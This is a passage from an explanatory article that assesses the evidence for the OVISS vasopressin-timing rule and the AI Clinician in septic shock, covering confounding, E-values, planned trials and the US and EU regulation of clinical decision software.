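| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
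| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

### Does the OVISS result hold up?

In the same patients, the weighted estimate was 31 points higher for the rule than for doctors, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 52. Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether each doctor's action matched the rule. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, matching was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, range 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died, so if the association were causal, it would mean roughly five fewer deaths per hundred patients.

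The association depended on choices that earlier sections showed to be unreliable. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, and the range included 1, which means no effect. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, ask for another version in which the small rewards can never outweigh a death.

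Unrecorded differences in care could also explain the result. The data did not include when patients received antibiotics or when doctors controlled the source of infection. A team that does both promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and its patients may survive because of the antibiotics and source control.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong such a factor would have to be with an *E-value*. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is:

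$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When deaths are this common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90. Its inverse, 1.11, gives the published E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole association if it went with both a 46% higher chance of matching the rule and a 46% higher chance of survival. By the same formula, increases of about 27% in both would be enough to make the uncertainty range include no effect. Prompt, effective treatment of the infection could plausibly go with differences that large.

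One of the researchers' own checks is also hard to reconcile with a large benefit. They tested a rule that starts vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock begins and found no association with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, range 0.94 to 1.30). They intended this as a test that should find no association, but the rule is fairly similar to one that treats 87% of patients at a median of four hours. The choice of patients and the exact timing may matter a lot, but confounding seems a simpler explanation for at least part of the 19%.

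The rule did beat three simple alternatives, which started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when MAP was below 65 at least 12 hours into shock. Murray and colleagues object that such rules act too late to be useful comparisons, and suggest a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min instead. They also cite pooled randomised trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs reduced deaths by about 5% (range 13% fewer to 4% more).

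There is still a reasonable case for the rule. A subgroup analysis of VASST, an earlier randomised trial, suggested that vasopressin might help patients with less severe shock. If doctors usually start it too late, the average result of those trials could understate the benefit of starting it at the right time. The Bottom Line questions the reward and the learning method, which did not penalise untried treatments, but supports testing a policy of this kind in practice with a human checking its decisions.

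### Why one decision is easier to judge

Doctors can compare the OVISS rule with existing guidance and trials. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches about 0.25–0.50 µg/kg/min, and patients in the VANISH trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16. The rule's median is between these, at 0.20. No trial offers a similar comparison for a particular four-hour combination of fluid and vasopressor.

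Deciding when to start vasopressin also involves far fewer possible courses of treatment. Over 120 hours, a doctor can start it in any one hour or not at all, which gives 121 possibilities. With 25 treatments at each of 14 steps, the AI Clinician has about $4 \times 10^{19}$. Its advice fits poorly with normal practice, because doctors usually set a blood-pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. By contrast, doctors already decide whether to start vasopressin.

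Narrowing the question does not remove confounding, and it leaves out how much vasopressin to give and when to stop. The Bottom Line adds that the decision interacts with other treatments, which makes the rule harder to test in practice.

### What trials and bedside studies exist

Randomised trials have begun to test the timing of vasopressin, but not the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until they reach 0.4. Each hospital switches between the two strategies. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants.

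The OVISS rule's typical starting point lies between those two thresholds. A clear benefit from the lower threshold would support the rule's general direction, but would not show that the algorithm chose the right patients.

*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This weakens the case for starting it earlier in most patients. A rule that selects the right patients for earlier vasopressin could still help, but one that recommends it for nearly nine in ten patients excludes few of them.

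The AI Clinician's developers have planned tests on real patients. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes running the system silently on an estimated 15 patients. Imperial's *AI Clinician XP2* would show advice at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants. Doctors would record whether each dose looked appropriate, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were giving it, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*. The registry copies list the silent study as enrolling and the bedside study as not yet enrolling, and neither appears to have any published results.

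These studies are far too small to measure an effect on survival. According to an estimate in the silent study's registration, the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms, much less than the near-elimination of deaths implied by its published score. If mortality fell from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If doctors followed the advice only half the time and the benefit halved, the trial would need about four times as many.

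Evidence from hospitals is stronger for software that only detects sepsis than for software that recommends treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, an early-warning system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. Recognising sepsis sooner may save lives, but that isn't evidence that an algorithm can choose the right dose of norepinephrine.

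### What regulators require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A list of the readings that influenced a recommendation may not meet this condition, especially when doctors find the list implausible.

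The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs treatment decisions in its highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess such software before sale. Regulators also require a clear statement of a device's intended purpose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* suggests this statement might allow junior doctors to use some tools only when they can reach a senior colleague.
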